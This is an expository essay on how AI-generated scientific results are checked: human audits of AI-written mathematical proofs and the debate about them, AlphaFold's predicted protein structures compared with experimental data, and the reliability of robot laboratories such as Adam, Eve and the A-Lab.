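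Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be "Look for a counterexample", and he suspects the whole list is fairly short. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals* without hesitation. Judgements like these help other mathematicians decide what to try next, and they came from people who had worked through the argument or discussed it with someone who had.

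### The audit of the ten proofs

The August results came with Lean proofs from the start, but no such companion paper. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises 18 assessments of the written proofs. Each of the ten chapters received at least one, and no confirmed error in a main result remains.

A reviewer of chapter 6, on quantum games, thought that one formula had the wrong sign. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which changed the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was right about the garbled formula but did not apply to the one in the manuscript, and the reviewers withdrew it. One reviewer of chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of convex bodies, wanted major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check.

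Later research gave some of the results more support. It produced a stronger hardness theorem for the lattice problem in chapter 7. Another mathematician, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture, so OpenAI's proof is no longer the only evidence that the conjecture is false. But OpenAI claims an infinite family of counterexamples, and the later work gives only a pair.

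The audit's 18 assessments are weaker evidence than 18 independent reviews of complete proofs would be. Some reviewers wrote more than one report, some reports examined only parts of a proof, and Sienicki and Sienicki helped to produce the reviews they summarise. The audit adds little to the Lean proofs as a check on correctness, but it is more useful on matters that Lean does not cover. For example, reviewers of chapter 5 accepted the theorem but thought the text gave too little credit to established methods.

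### Does free checking just move the work?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the backlog of certified but unjudged theorems will grow as theorems become cheaper to produce. Suppose a certified theorem costs g to produce, an expert needs a hours to judge whether its statement is faithful to the intended claim, and the experts in a field have H hours to spare. Machines can then produce budget / g theorems, while people can judge only H / a. As g falls towards zero, the first number grows and the second stays the same. Referees who read a proof line by line used to check the statement along the way, because they could not follow the argument without understanding its objects. Once a kernel checks the proof, someone has to do the dull work of checking the statement separately.

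They also argue that no machine can ever take over this job. Before a machine could compare a formal statement with an informal question, someone would have to formalise the question, and then someone would have to check that formalisation too.

Kallel and El Louadi's main example is the Connes result. Within a day of its release, a critic claimed that the groups in the proof lacked a property the conjecture requires. Others disputed this, and after four weeks they could find no public record of a qualified specialist reading the 223 lines and ruling on them. OpenAI's metadata described the Lean development as "agent-reviewed". The unit distance result, by contrast, had a human-verified version on the day of the announcement.

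That contrast has a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had shown the unit distance proof to mathematicians beforehand, and Litt describes spending a weekend on variants of it. The Connes dispute is also a poor example of a problem that a kernel cannot settle. The critic was questioning a derivation, which Lean does check. Kallel and El Louadi themselves note that the Lean statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way, so a proof that passes a sound kernel must show that the groups have it.

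Their measurements also suggest that experts have less to check. An expert used to have to examine both the proof and the statement, but now needs to examine only the statement, which is under 0.3% of the text. Even if machines cannot certify a match, they can find mismatches, as they did in 11 of the *Annals* formalisations after people had looked at them.

Each theorem takes people even less work to check when they agree on its statement in advance. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, changing only things like imports and notation. People with no stake in the proof could inspect the statement before the proof existed, and anyone who later attempts the problem can reuse it.

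So Kallel and El Louadi are right that H / a sets a limit, but a has become much smaller for correctness. It has hardly changed for novelty and importance, and theorems now arrive faster.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026 Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medallists. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argue that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026), they warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts may destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They add that rushed announcements leave no time to write a result up properly, isolate its new methods or credit earlier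 work.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind was among the critics, and his reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that no single person can fully absorb the thousands of pages in the classification of finite simple groups either. He argues that groups of mathematicians can interpret a machine's proofs as they interpret one another's. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics*, agrees with the medallists about the companies and says the mathematical community has not lived up to the same ideal.

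Both critics accept the aim. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, supports it on practical grounds, because people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions they need answered. William Thurston made a similar point in 1994: "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

A mathematician who has only the Lean file still has a true theorem that others can use. In interpretability, few people want the measurement for its own sake. When a researcher reports that head 9.9 copies names, the measured drop in the logit difference is evidence for that explanation, which people hope to use to predict what the model will do on other text. A kernel could at most certify the arithmetic behind the measurement, but the agent that studied head 9.9 went wrong when it concluded from the measurement that the head copies names.

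## AlphaFold structures compared with experiment

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues, folded into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, takes the order of the residues and predicts the coordinates of the atoms. Experimenters can check those coordinates by measuring the molecule. No program can certify them the way Lean's kernel certifies a proof, because they are a claim about real molecules.

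Measuring the structure of one protein takes months to years of work, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. AlphaFold predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in about a minute on one graphics processor. When AlphaFold came out, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, covered around 100,000 different proteins. A year later, the AlphaFold Database held 214 million predictions, according to Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) in *AlphaFold two years on*.

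Experiments can therefore check only a small fraction of AlphaFold's predictions. Biologists make do with a blind test of the method, the method's own estimate of its accuracy at each residue, and experimental data for the proteins that have been measured.

### The blind test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. John Moult and other scientists started it after a series of prediction methods were reported to be impressive but did not hold up in use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure.

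The measured structures come from laboratories that have recently solved a protein's structure, or are close to solving it, and have not yet released it. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the laboratories give the protein's sequence to the organisers, who pass it on to the competing teams, usually with a three-week deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. They see only group numbers, so they don't know whose work they are scoring.

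The main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), or GDT for short. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can. For each residue it then finds the distance between the two positions of the alpha carbon, an atom in the backbone of the chain. The distances are in ångströms (Å), and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If P1 is the percentage of residues that lie within 1 Å of their measured position, and so on, then

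GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

Suppose a model of a 200-residue protein places 120 residues within 1 Å of their experimental positions, 160 within 2 Å, 184 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 92 and 100, and the GDT is their average, 83. On a rough scale from Lupas and colleagues, a score near 20 is mostly chance, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. The score doesn't capture fine detail well. A model in which every alpha carbon is 0.9 Å out of place still gets 100, and the score excludes side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone and do much of the protein's chemistry.

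In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4. Even on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models stayed below 60. Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next-best method, measured on the best-fitting 95% of residues.

The assessors were suspicious. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues could test this with a receptor from a microbe's membrane. Their laboratory had held X-ray data on the receptor for almost a decade without being able to work out its structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer. With the AlphaFold model, they solved the structure readily. Measured against that structure, the AlphaFold model scored about 80 and the best rival models about 55.

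CASP tests many predictions against each experimental structure. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in the 2024 round, CASP16. That is more than 1,200 predictions per target. But the result for each method is an average over about a hundred molecules, so a biologist can learn from it that AlphaFold is usually right about single chains, but not whether it is right about the particular protein she is studying.

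CASP16 showed almost no improvement on 2022 for single chains. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that for most proteins, predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Large proteins are the main exception. The best prediction scored below 90 for 21 structures or parts of structures, and only three of these came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

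Predictions of complexes, in which several chains fit together, have more room for improvement. Their score combines the share of real contacts between chains that appear in the model with the share of the model's contacts that are real. The best models averaged about 0.8 out of 1. Antibodies bound to their targets were harder to predict, and scores were poor for three of the eight.

The seventeenth round ended with a meeting in Rome in late 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single chains and complexes, according to a Xinhua report by Mao and Yang (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and picks among their structures. First place only ranks a team against other methods, so a team can win whether its structures are 1 Å or 5 Å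 from the measured ones.

### From lDDT to pLDDT

A biologist studying one protein needs an estimate of how accurate AlphaFold's prediction is for that protein, and preferably for each part of it. AlphaFold provides this by giving every residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. pLDDT is a prediction of another score, the lDDT (local distance difference test), which anyone can compute by comparing the predicted structure with the real one once it has been measured.

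*Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes the calculation. For one residue, using alpha carbons only, it goes like this:

1. In the measured structure, find every other residue within 15 Å.
2. Measure the distance to each of these neighbours in the real structure and again in the predicted one, and take the difference.
3. Work out the share of neighbours for which the difference is under 0.5 Å, then under 1, 2 and 4 Å.
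4. Average the four shares and multiply by 100.

Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 10 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 14 to within 1 Å, 17 to within 2 Å and 19 to within 4 Å. The shares are 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, which average 0.75, so the residue's lDDT is 75 out of 100.

The lDDT calculation doesn't require laying one structure over the other. If a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and the prediction gets both halves right but the angle between them wrong, the GDT drops a long way because any placement that fits one half leaves the other far off. The lDDT hardly changes except near the hinge. A high pLDDT is therefore weak evidence about how the large pieces of a protein sit relative to each other. AlphaFold has a separate output, the predicted aligned error, which estimates the uncertainty in the relative position of each pair of residues.

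DeepMind trained the confidence score on proteins with measured structures, so the training program could compute the true lDDT of every predicted structure. A small network at the end of AlphaFold learned to predict this value from the main network's activations. For a protein whose structure nobody has measured, only the predicted lDDT is available.

Jumper and colleagues tested the guesses on 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

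lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17.

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 would thus have a true score of about 88.6 on average. But the correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for only about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains and can be well off for a particular protein.

AlphaFold 2's own score is nevertheless hard to beat. In CASP16, one group supplied about 8,000 alternative models for each of many targets, and other groups had to pick the most accurate ones without seeing the experimental structure. On the 24 single-chain targets where the choice made a real difference, picking by AlphaFold 2's score typically gave a model about 0.02 worse than the best available, on an lDDT scale from 0 to 1. The best independent methods typically picked models about 0.05 worse than the best available.

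Systems without a trained score of this kind do much worse. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose coding agents to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

### Comparing predictions with electron density

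After AlphaFold's release, some biologists suggested that its structures were as good as those in the PDB, or even better, because they had fewer side chains in unlikely positions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, using data from 102 crystal structures.

In X-ray crystallography, the experimenter fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and records how strongly it scatters them in each direction. A computer uses these measurements to calculate an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are. The experimenter then builds a model of the atoms that fits the map and deposits it in the PDB.

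A deposited model is thus somebody's interpretation of a map and can contain mistakes. *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* examined PDB entries with fairly blurred maps, at a resolution of 3 to 5 Å. About one in six appeared to contain a register error, in which a stretch of the chain is shifted along so that residues occupy their neighbours' places. If a prediction disagrees with a deposited model, either could be wrong. AlphaFold also learned from deposited models, so even when the two agree, they might share a mistake. Both can be checked against the map, which is closer to the measurement.

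A map is also partly inferred. Calculating it requires the strength and phase (the position of the wave within its cycle) of each scattered beam, but the detector records only the strength. Crystallographers often get the phases from a model of the protein, which biases the map towards that model. To avoid bias towards the deposited models, Terwilliger and colleagues used maps made without them. According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues, these maps came from an automated procedure that started from AlphaFold predictions. Any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

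The deposited models still fitted the map much better. Their average correlation with it was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions, according to UCSF's *AlphaFold2 vs. Crystal Structures*, a set of notes on the study. The researchers then bent each prediction smoothly until its overall shape matched the deposited model. That raised the average correlation to 0.67, so large-scale distortion explains roughly a third of the gap, and much of the rest must come from local errors.

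Some disagreement is natural, because proteins flex and different crystals squeeze them differently. To allow for this, Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of measured structures of the same protein crystallised in two different arrangements. The table shows the errors at each level of confidence, with these pairs in the last row.

| pLDDT of the residue | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
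|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Each error is the distance between a residue's alpha carbon in the prediction and in the deposited model, measured after the two structures are aligned. The percentages therefore count residues, not proteins, and don't mean that 10% of the proteins predicted with high confidence are wrong and the other 90% are right.

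Consider a protein of 300 residues, 200 with a pLDDT above 90, 60 between 80 and 90, and 40 below 70. The expected number off by more than 2 Å is

200 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.22 + 40 × 0.77 = 20 + 13.2 + 30.8 = 64.

A biologist who deletes every residue with a pLDDT below 70 removes about 31 of the 64 bad residues and loses only 9 good ones. About 33 bad residues stay in the model, and 20 of those are in the part with the highest confidence, where the score can't be used to identify them. The errors probably won't be spread evenly. When AlphaFold bends a region slightly, all the residues in it move together, so one protein may have no such errors while another has a whole misplaced segment. In one of the study's examples, PDB entry 7WAA, the prediction was within 0.5 Å of the deposited model. In another, 7S5L, it was 2.1 Å off and parts of it did not match the map, although every residue shown had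 a pLDDT above 90.

If a laboratory accepted every residue with a confidence score above 90 as correct to within 2 Å, about 10% of those residues would be off by more than that. Some of these differences are real movement, so the 10% should be compared with the 5% for two crystal forms. Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?*, written with members of the team, describes the errors as about twice as large as those of good experimental structures.

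Side chains showed a similar pattern. Among residues with a pLDDT above 70, 20% of the side chains were at least 1.5 Å from their positions in the deposited model, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of crystal forms, the figures were 6% and 2%. Misplaced backbones might have caused some of these differences, so the researchers repeated the comparison only where the backbone angles agreed, and the results barely changed. The predictions were no more accurate for residues that matter for the protein's function than for the others.

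The study probably makes AlphaFold look somewhat better than it is on an average protein. Its crystals gave unusually good data, and few of the residues had low-confidence predictions. In a larger comparison by DeepMind, cited in UCSF's notes, the median error for a whole chain was 2.3 Å, against 1.0 Å in this study. Only about 40% of the residues in human proteins have high-confidence predictions, according to the same notes. However, Terwilliger and colleagues ran AlphaFold on one chain at a time, without the partners that some of the proteins had in the crystal, which could make its predictions look worse. They reported medians so that the worst of these cases would not dominate.

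A protein's crystal structure may differ from its structure in solution, which nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can measure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a study of 904 human proteins that scored AlphaFold's models and the deposited NMR structures on how well they fitted the NMR data. AlphaFold's models were clearly better for 30% of the proteins, and the deposited structures were clearly better for 2%. How much an experimental structure improves on a prediction depends a good deal on the type of experiment.

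### Predictions as starting hypotheses

Terwilliger and colleagues advise biologists to treat AlphaFold's output as a very good hypothesis. Two years earlier, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues at DeepMind had called the predictions "actionable structural hypotheses" in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021). In the laboratory, this means using the prediction to make the experiment easier, then using the data to correct the prediction.

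Crystallographers do this through molecular replacement, the usual way to recover the missing phases. They take a model that resembles their protein, find the position in the crystal where it best explains the measured intensities, and calculate phases from it. The method generally works if the model is within about 1.5 Å of the truth. Before AlphaFold, it depended on someone having already solved a similar protein. Terwilliger and Williams (2024), in *Using AlphaFold predictions for structure determination*, lay out the newer procedure:

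1. Predict the structure, delete the low-confidence parts, and split the rest into pieces whose internal arrangement AlphaFold is sure about.
2. Place the pieces in the crystal and calculate a first map.
3. Rebuild the model wherever it disagrees with the map.
4. Give the rebuilt model back to AlphaFold as a template, predict again, and repeat.

Errors become visible in the third step. Misplaced atoms sit where the map has little density, and the map shows density where the model has no atoms. Because the phases came from the prediction, the map is biased towards it, and a careless experimenter could mistake that bias for confirmation. Crystallographers guard against this with the free R value. As a blind test, they set aside a small part of the measured intensities before fitting the model, and afterwards check how well it predicts them.

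Kovalevskiy and colleagues report a trial on 215 structures that had originally needed additional experiments to find the phases, probably because molecular replacement had failed. Molecular replacement with AlphaFold models worked for 208 of them. Automated rebuilding then produced what the researchers counted as a high-quality model in 87% of cases, but this only required at least half the alpha carbons to lie within 2 Å of the deposited structure, and a person still has to finish the model.

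Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) produces density maps from images of frozen molecules, without crystals. Many of these maps are too blurred to build a model from scratch but clear enough to show whether an existing model fits. *Using Predicted models in Phenix (cryo-EM)*, Liebschner's workshop slides from May 2026, uses part of an antibody at about 3 Å resolution as an example. AlphaFold predicted a loop incorrectly where the chain touches its neighbours, and gave that loop low confidence. The software removes the loop and fits the rest of the model into the map, and the experimenter builds the missing piece from the density. Two groups used AlphaFold models of individual parts to assemble most of the nuclear pore complex, a very large gateway in the cell nucleus, with much coarser maps at 12 to 23 Å.

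A laboratory can also test one consequence of a prediction, which is far cheaper than measuring the structure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues give the example of midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy certain other proteins. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for protein complexes, predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a short strand of the target protein. If so, damaging the strand should stop the binding. The researchers mutated or deleted the strand in several targets, and midnolin no longer bound them. This tests the part of the prediction that the biologists wanted to use, though it doesn't confirm the position of every atom.

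How much checking a prediction needs depends on its use. Paul Adams, one of Terwilliger's co-authors, told Berkeley Lab that the predictions work well for broad comparisons in the study of evolution. But he sees no substitute for experimental data in designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein, where a misplaced side chain can ruin the result.

### Ligands and alternative shapes

AlphaFold 2 does not model ligands (smaller molecules that bind to a protein), ions or chemical modifications, any of which can alter a protein's shape. AlphaFold 3 also predicts ligands, and in CASP16 it did this better than all the competing groups, with a median error just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count an error under 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy a chemist choosing the next compound to make, and suggest a threshold of 1 Å. About half of AlphaFold 3's results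 met that threshold.

A correct structure also does not show how strongly the ligand binds, which is often what a chemist wants to know. In CASP16, predictions of binding strength agreed only loosely with the measured order. They did not improve when the organisers gave the teams the experimental structures and asked them to predict again.

Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold normally produces only one. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one shape. The assessors counted five partial successes, and a team predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy in only one of them. Sometimes the assessors could not tell whether a prediction was wrong. For one piece of HIV's RNA, the closest prediction lay between two measured shapes, so it might be a mistake or a real shape that the experiment had missed.

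### Familiar and unfamiliar molecules

CASP withholds the structure of each target, but it can't withhold similar structures already in the PDB. A network could do well by adjusting a similar structure from its training data, and then fail on a molecule that has no such match. A high score in a blind test therefore can't distinguish memorisation from a more general ability unless the organisers sort the targets by how much they resemble the training data. A blind test of explanations for neural networks would need the same sorting.

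AlphaFold 2 does well on this check for single protein chains. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it, meaning no sequence match above 40%. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, again leaving out the worst 5% of each chain, and copying close relatives can't explain that result. AlphaFold does still rely on the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, which are part of its input, and its accuracy drops considerably when there are fewer than about 30 of them.

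The record is weaker for complexes, even with the newer models. The ligand targets in CASP16 came almost entirely from drug companies' work on well-known proteins. The PDB already had structures of those proteins with other ligands, and it had fragments similar to many of the compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say this probably helped, and cite a recent benchmark in which the accuracy of such methods "degrades dramatically" on novel complexes. AlphaFold 3's median of about 1 Å therefore applies to familiar proteins. Only one target in the round had a new class of compound. One group predicted it correctly, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how often that would happen.

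Predictions for RNA, a chain molecule like protein but with different building blocks, show the same dependence. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost every prediction was poor where the PDB held no related structure. Deep learning did no better than older methods. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* (2026) finds that predictions for complexes of RNA with protein were better where a similar interface was available as a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues blame a shortage of data more than anything special about RNA, as the PDB gained only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. On that view, more experiments would improve predictions. They would also be the only way to tell whether the models had improved on unfamiliar molecules or were just being tested on fewer of them.

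Antibodies pose a different problem because AlphaFold infers which parts of two proteins touch partly from mutations that occurred together over evolution, and an antibody has no such shared history with its target. The most successful group in CASP16 partly overcame this by combining AlphaFold with an older program that uses physics to fit molecules together. The coding agents in Dream-Folding-Bench also relied on existing knowledge, and their accuracy fell sharply when Zheng and colleagues removed their access to the databases.

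## Robot laboratories: Adam, Eve and the A-Lab

A robot laboratory both makes predictions and tests them, whereas AlphaFold predicts protein structures and leaves the measurements to others. The laboratory's software proposes a hypothesis and designs an experiment, its robots carry out the experiment, and more software interprets the result. The OECD calls these machines robot scientists and notes that other fields call them self-driving labs or closed-loop platforms. It names Adam as the first to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

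Checking a claim by experiment requires running the experiment properly and working out which explanations the result rules out. Robots have become reliable at running experiments, but most of the problems have come from interpreting the results.

### How Adam tested a yeast gene

Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University built Adam to study baker's yeast, and published its first discoveries in 2009. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast, but not which genes encode the enzymes, the proteins that speed up those reactions. Adam's task was to find those genes.

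One of these enzymes carries out a step in making the amino acid lysine. Researchers had studied it since the 1950s without establishing which genes encode it. Adam approached the problem in five steps.

1. **Model.** Adam holds a logical model of yeast metabolism, with about 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. It searches the model for reactions that have no known gene and whose loss should affect growth.
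2. **Hypothesis.** Adam's database contained a rat gene for the same enzyme. A search for similar yeast genes found three, and the closest match was a gene called YER152C, whose function nobody knew. Adam's hypothesis was that YER152C encodes the enzyme.
3. **Prediction.** If that is right, yeast without the gene should respond differently from ordinary yeast to extra doses of compounds close to this step in the lysine pathway. Adam had three such compounds in stock, including lysine itself.
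4. **Experiment.** Robots took both strains from a freezer and grew them with and without each compound. A plate has 96 small wells, so each of the four combinations got 24 wells. A sensor measured the density of the cells at least every half hour, for up to five days.
5. **Decision.** A program tested whether the two strains really did respond differently.

Slow growth alone would prove little. A missing gene can slow yeast down for many reasons, and extra food may help any strain. Adam therefore compared the effect of the compound on the two strains:

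(growth without the gene, with compound − without compound) compared with (ordinary growth, with compound − without compound).

The program used these differences to predict which strain a sample came from. For YER152C it was right 74% of the time. Adam then shuffled the labels at random and repeated the test many times. The program did as well in only 3.3% of the shuffled trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That percentage is the P value, and Adam's builders accepted a hypothesis if it was below 5%.

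### Twelve confirmations and a probable mistake

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its builders count 12 as new and confirmed. For another six, a literature search found good evidence that other researchers had already found the answer, which was missing from Adam's database. One of the remaining two did not reach the 5% threshold, and the other was probably wrong.

The six known genes served as an accidental blind test. Five passed, but the sixth had a P value of 14%, so Adam's test missed a correct hypothesis. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and they don't measure how often a wrong hypothesis would pass.

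Adam was probably wrong about a gene called BCY1, which it proposed encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The experiment seemed to support this very strongly. All 11 compounds that were predicted to affect the strain lacking BCY1 differently from the normal strain did so, and the P value was below 0.01%, far lower than for YER152C. But earlier experiments had shown that BCY1 encodes part of a system that regulates other enzymes, and losing that part could change the strain's growth in all these conditions. Adam could not have proposed this explanation because its model did not include regulation. The gene may do both jobs, but the growth data can't settle that. The P value shows that the strains really differed, but it doesn't favor one explanation of the difference over another.

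King and colleagues recognised that growth is indirect evidence, so they tested the lysine enzyme by hand with a different method. They produced the proteins encoded by YER152C and the two other candidate genes, purified them, and mixed each with the raw materials of the reaction. All three proteins made the expected product. The test used no living yeast, so regulation elsewhere in the cell could not explain the result. It supported the YER152C finding even though that finding had the weakest statistics of the 12 new ones.

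However, that test covered only three of the 20 hypotheses, including two of the 12 new ones. The only evidence for the other ten new hypotheses is from growth curves. Most of these ten have much lower P values than YER152C, but BCY1 also had a much lower P value.

The results also suggest why people had missed these genes for so long. If three genes can do the same job, deleting one leaves two others to do it. Of the 20 genes Adam studied, 14 have a close relative elsewhere in the yeast genome. King and colleagues also deleted the lysine genes in pairs, and one of these double deletions was lethal. In GPT-2 small, backup name movers similarly obscure the effect of removing a single attention head.

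Adam kept an unusually complete record. It made 6.6 million measurements of cell density, which form 26,495 growth curves. The builders described the investigation in a formal logical language, as more than 10,000 units of research nested ten levels deep. Someone who doubts the claim about YER152C can trace it to a single well on a single plate. The record makes it easy to check Adam's work and reanalyse the data, but it would not have helped with BCY1, where the measurements were fine and the model lacked the right alternative.

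### Choosing experiments, and repeating other people's

Adam can start more than a thousand experiments a day, but in most laboratories each experiment costs enough that the order matters. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a test of this in which an earlier robot from the same research programme had to rediscover the known functions of genes that yeast uses to make a group of amino acids. Eight of the genes were suitable, and nine compounds were available, each with its own price.

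Suppose eight explanations are still possible. If seven of them predict growth in an experiment and one predicts none, the result will usually eliminate only one. An experiment that splits them four against four always eliminates half, so three such experiments are enough to find the right one. A good strategy weighs how many explanations an experiment is likely to eliminate against the price of the compounds. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that such a strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The strategy was also competitive with human performance.

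These savings depend on the model containing the right explanation. The strategy picks experiments that distinguish between the explanations in the model, and would not spend money on testing them against an explanation the model lacks. When Adam later repeated the task with the whole loop automated, it did slightly better than the original robot, which is a decent check on the first result.

King's group built a second machine, Eve, and used it to check people's published findings. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three standards. A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under identical conditions, reproducible if other laboratories get it under similar conditions, and robust if it holds under a wide range of conditions.

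Software searched 12,260 papers for statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene in breast cancer cells. The researchers selected 74 of these statements that were of high medical interest. Two teams used Eve to test them on two types of breast cancer cell. They found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 statements, and of reproducibility or robustness for 22.

The other 52 statements may still be true. A drug may have the reported effect in the original researchers' cells but not in Eve's, and a small effect may not reach statistical significance. The 22 successful findings held up in a different laboratory and with a different method, so they probably do not depend on some peculiarity of the original experiment. Eve could test so many statements because they were simple and had the same form ("drug X raises gene Y"). People still had to choose the statements and do part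 of the work, which is why Roper and colleagues call the process semi-automated.

### What the A-Lab did in 17 days

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates, some of which might be useful in batteries or electronics. Computers can predict far more stable compounds than chemists have time to make. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to close that gap.

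The researchers chose 57 target compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds. The database listed each target as theoretical, and each should be stable in air and have ingredients that were easy to get. The A-Lab then tried to make them by working through a repeated cycle of steps.

1. A machine-learning model proposed up to five recipes for each target, based on 33,343 recipes from the literature. A second model proposed a temperature.
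2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes.
3. A neural network compared the X-ray pattern with patterns simulated from known compounds and from the target, and named the compounds in the sample.
4. A further program adjusted the details to fit the pattern and estimated how much of each compound the sample contained.
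5. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted a success and stopped. Otherwise it used what it had learned about the reactions to choose another recipe.

In 17 days, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes. Its attempts to make one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, kept failing because the ingredients first turned into two compounds that had little tendency to react further. In the last step, the A-Lab found a different starting mixture that avoided those compounds, and estimated that the target made up 75% of the new product.

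All of this depends on reading the X-ray patterns correctly. A crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays that bounce off the layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. If λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is half the angle through which the beam turns, a peak can appear where

λ = 2d sin θ.

The positions of the peaks therefore show the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. A mixture's pattern contains the peaks of all its compounds, and some overlap. To test a proposed structure, a chemist calculates its expected pattern and adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is called Rietveld refinement. A good match doesn't prove that the structure is correct, because different structures can have nearly the same pattern.

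### The critics find no new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, as the article was originally titled, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. People made two more by reworking failed samples by hand. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new.

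They found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the article classed as full successes. The article classed the other seven as partial successes. Many of the analyses had more than one fault, so the numbers below add up to more than 36.

| Fault | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
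| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and chemists already know a disordered version | 24 |
| The A-Lab identified the compound correctly, but others had already reported it | 3 |

The most common fault concerns how atoms are ordered in the crystal. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate sites, while in the disordered form they share the same sites at random. Chemists have studied such disordered mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for many years.

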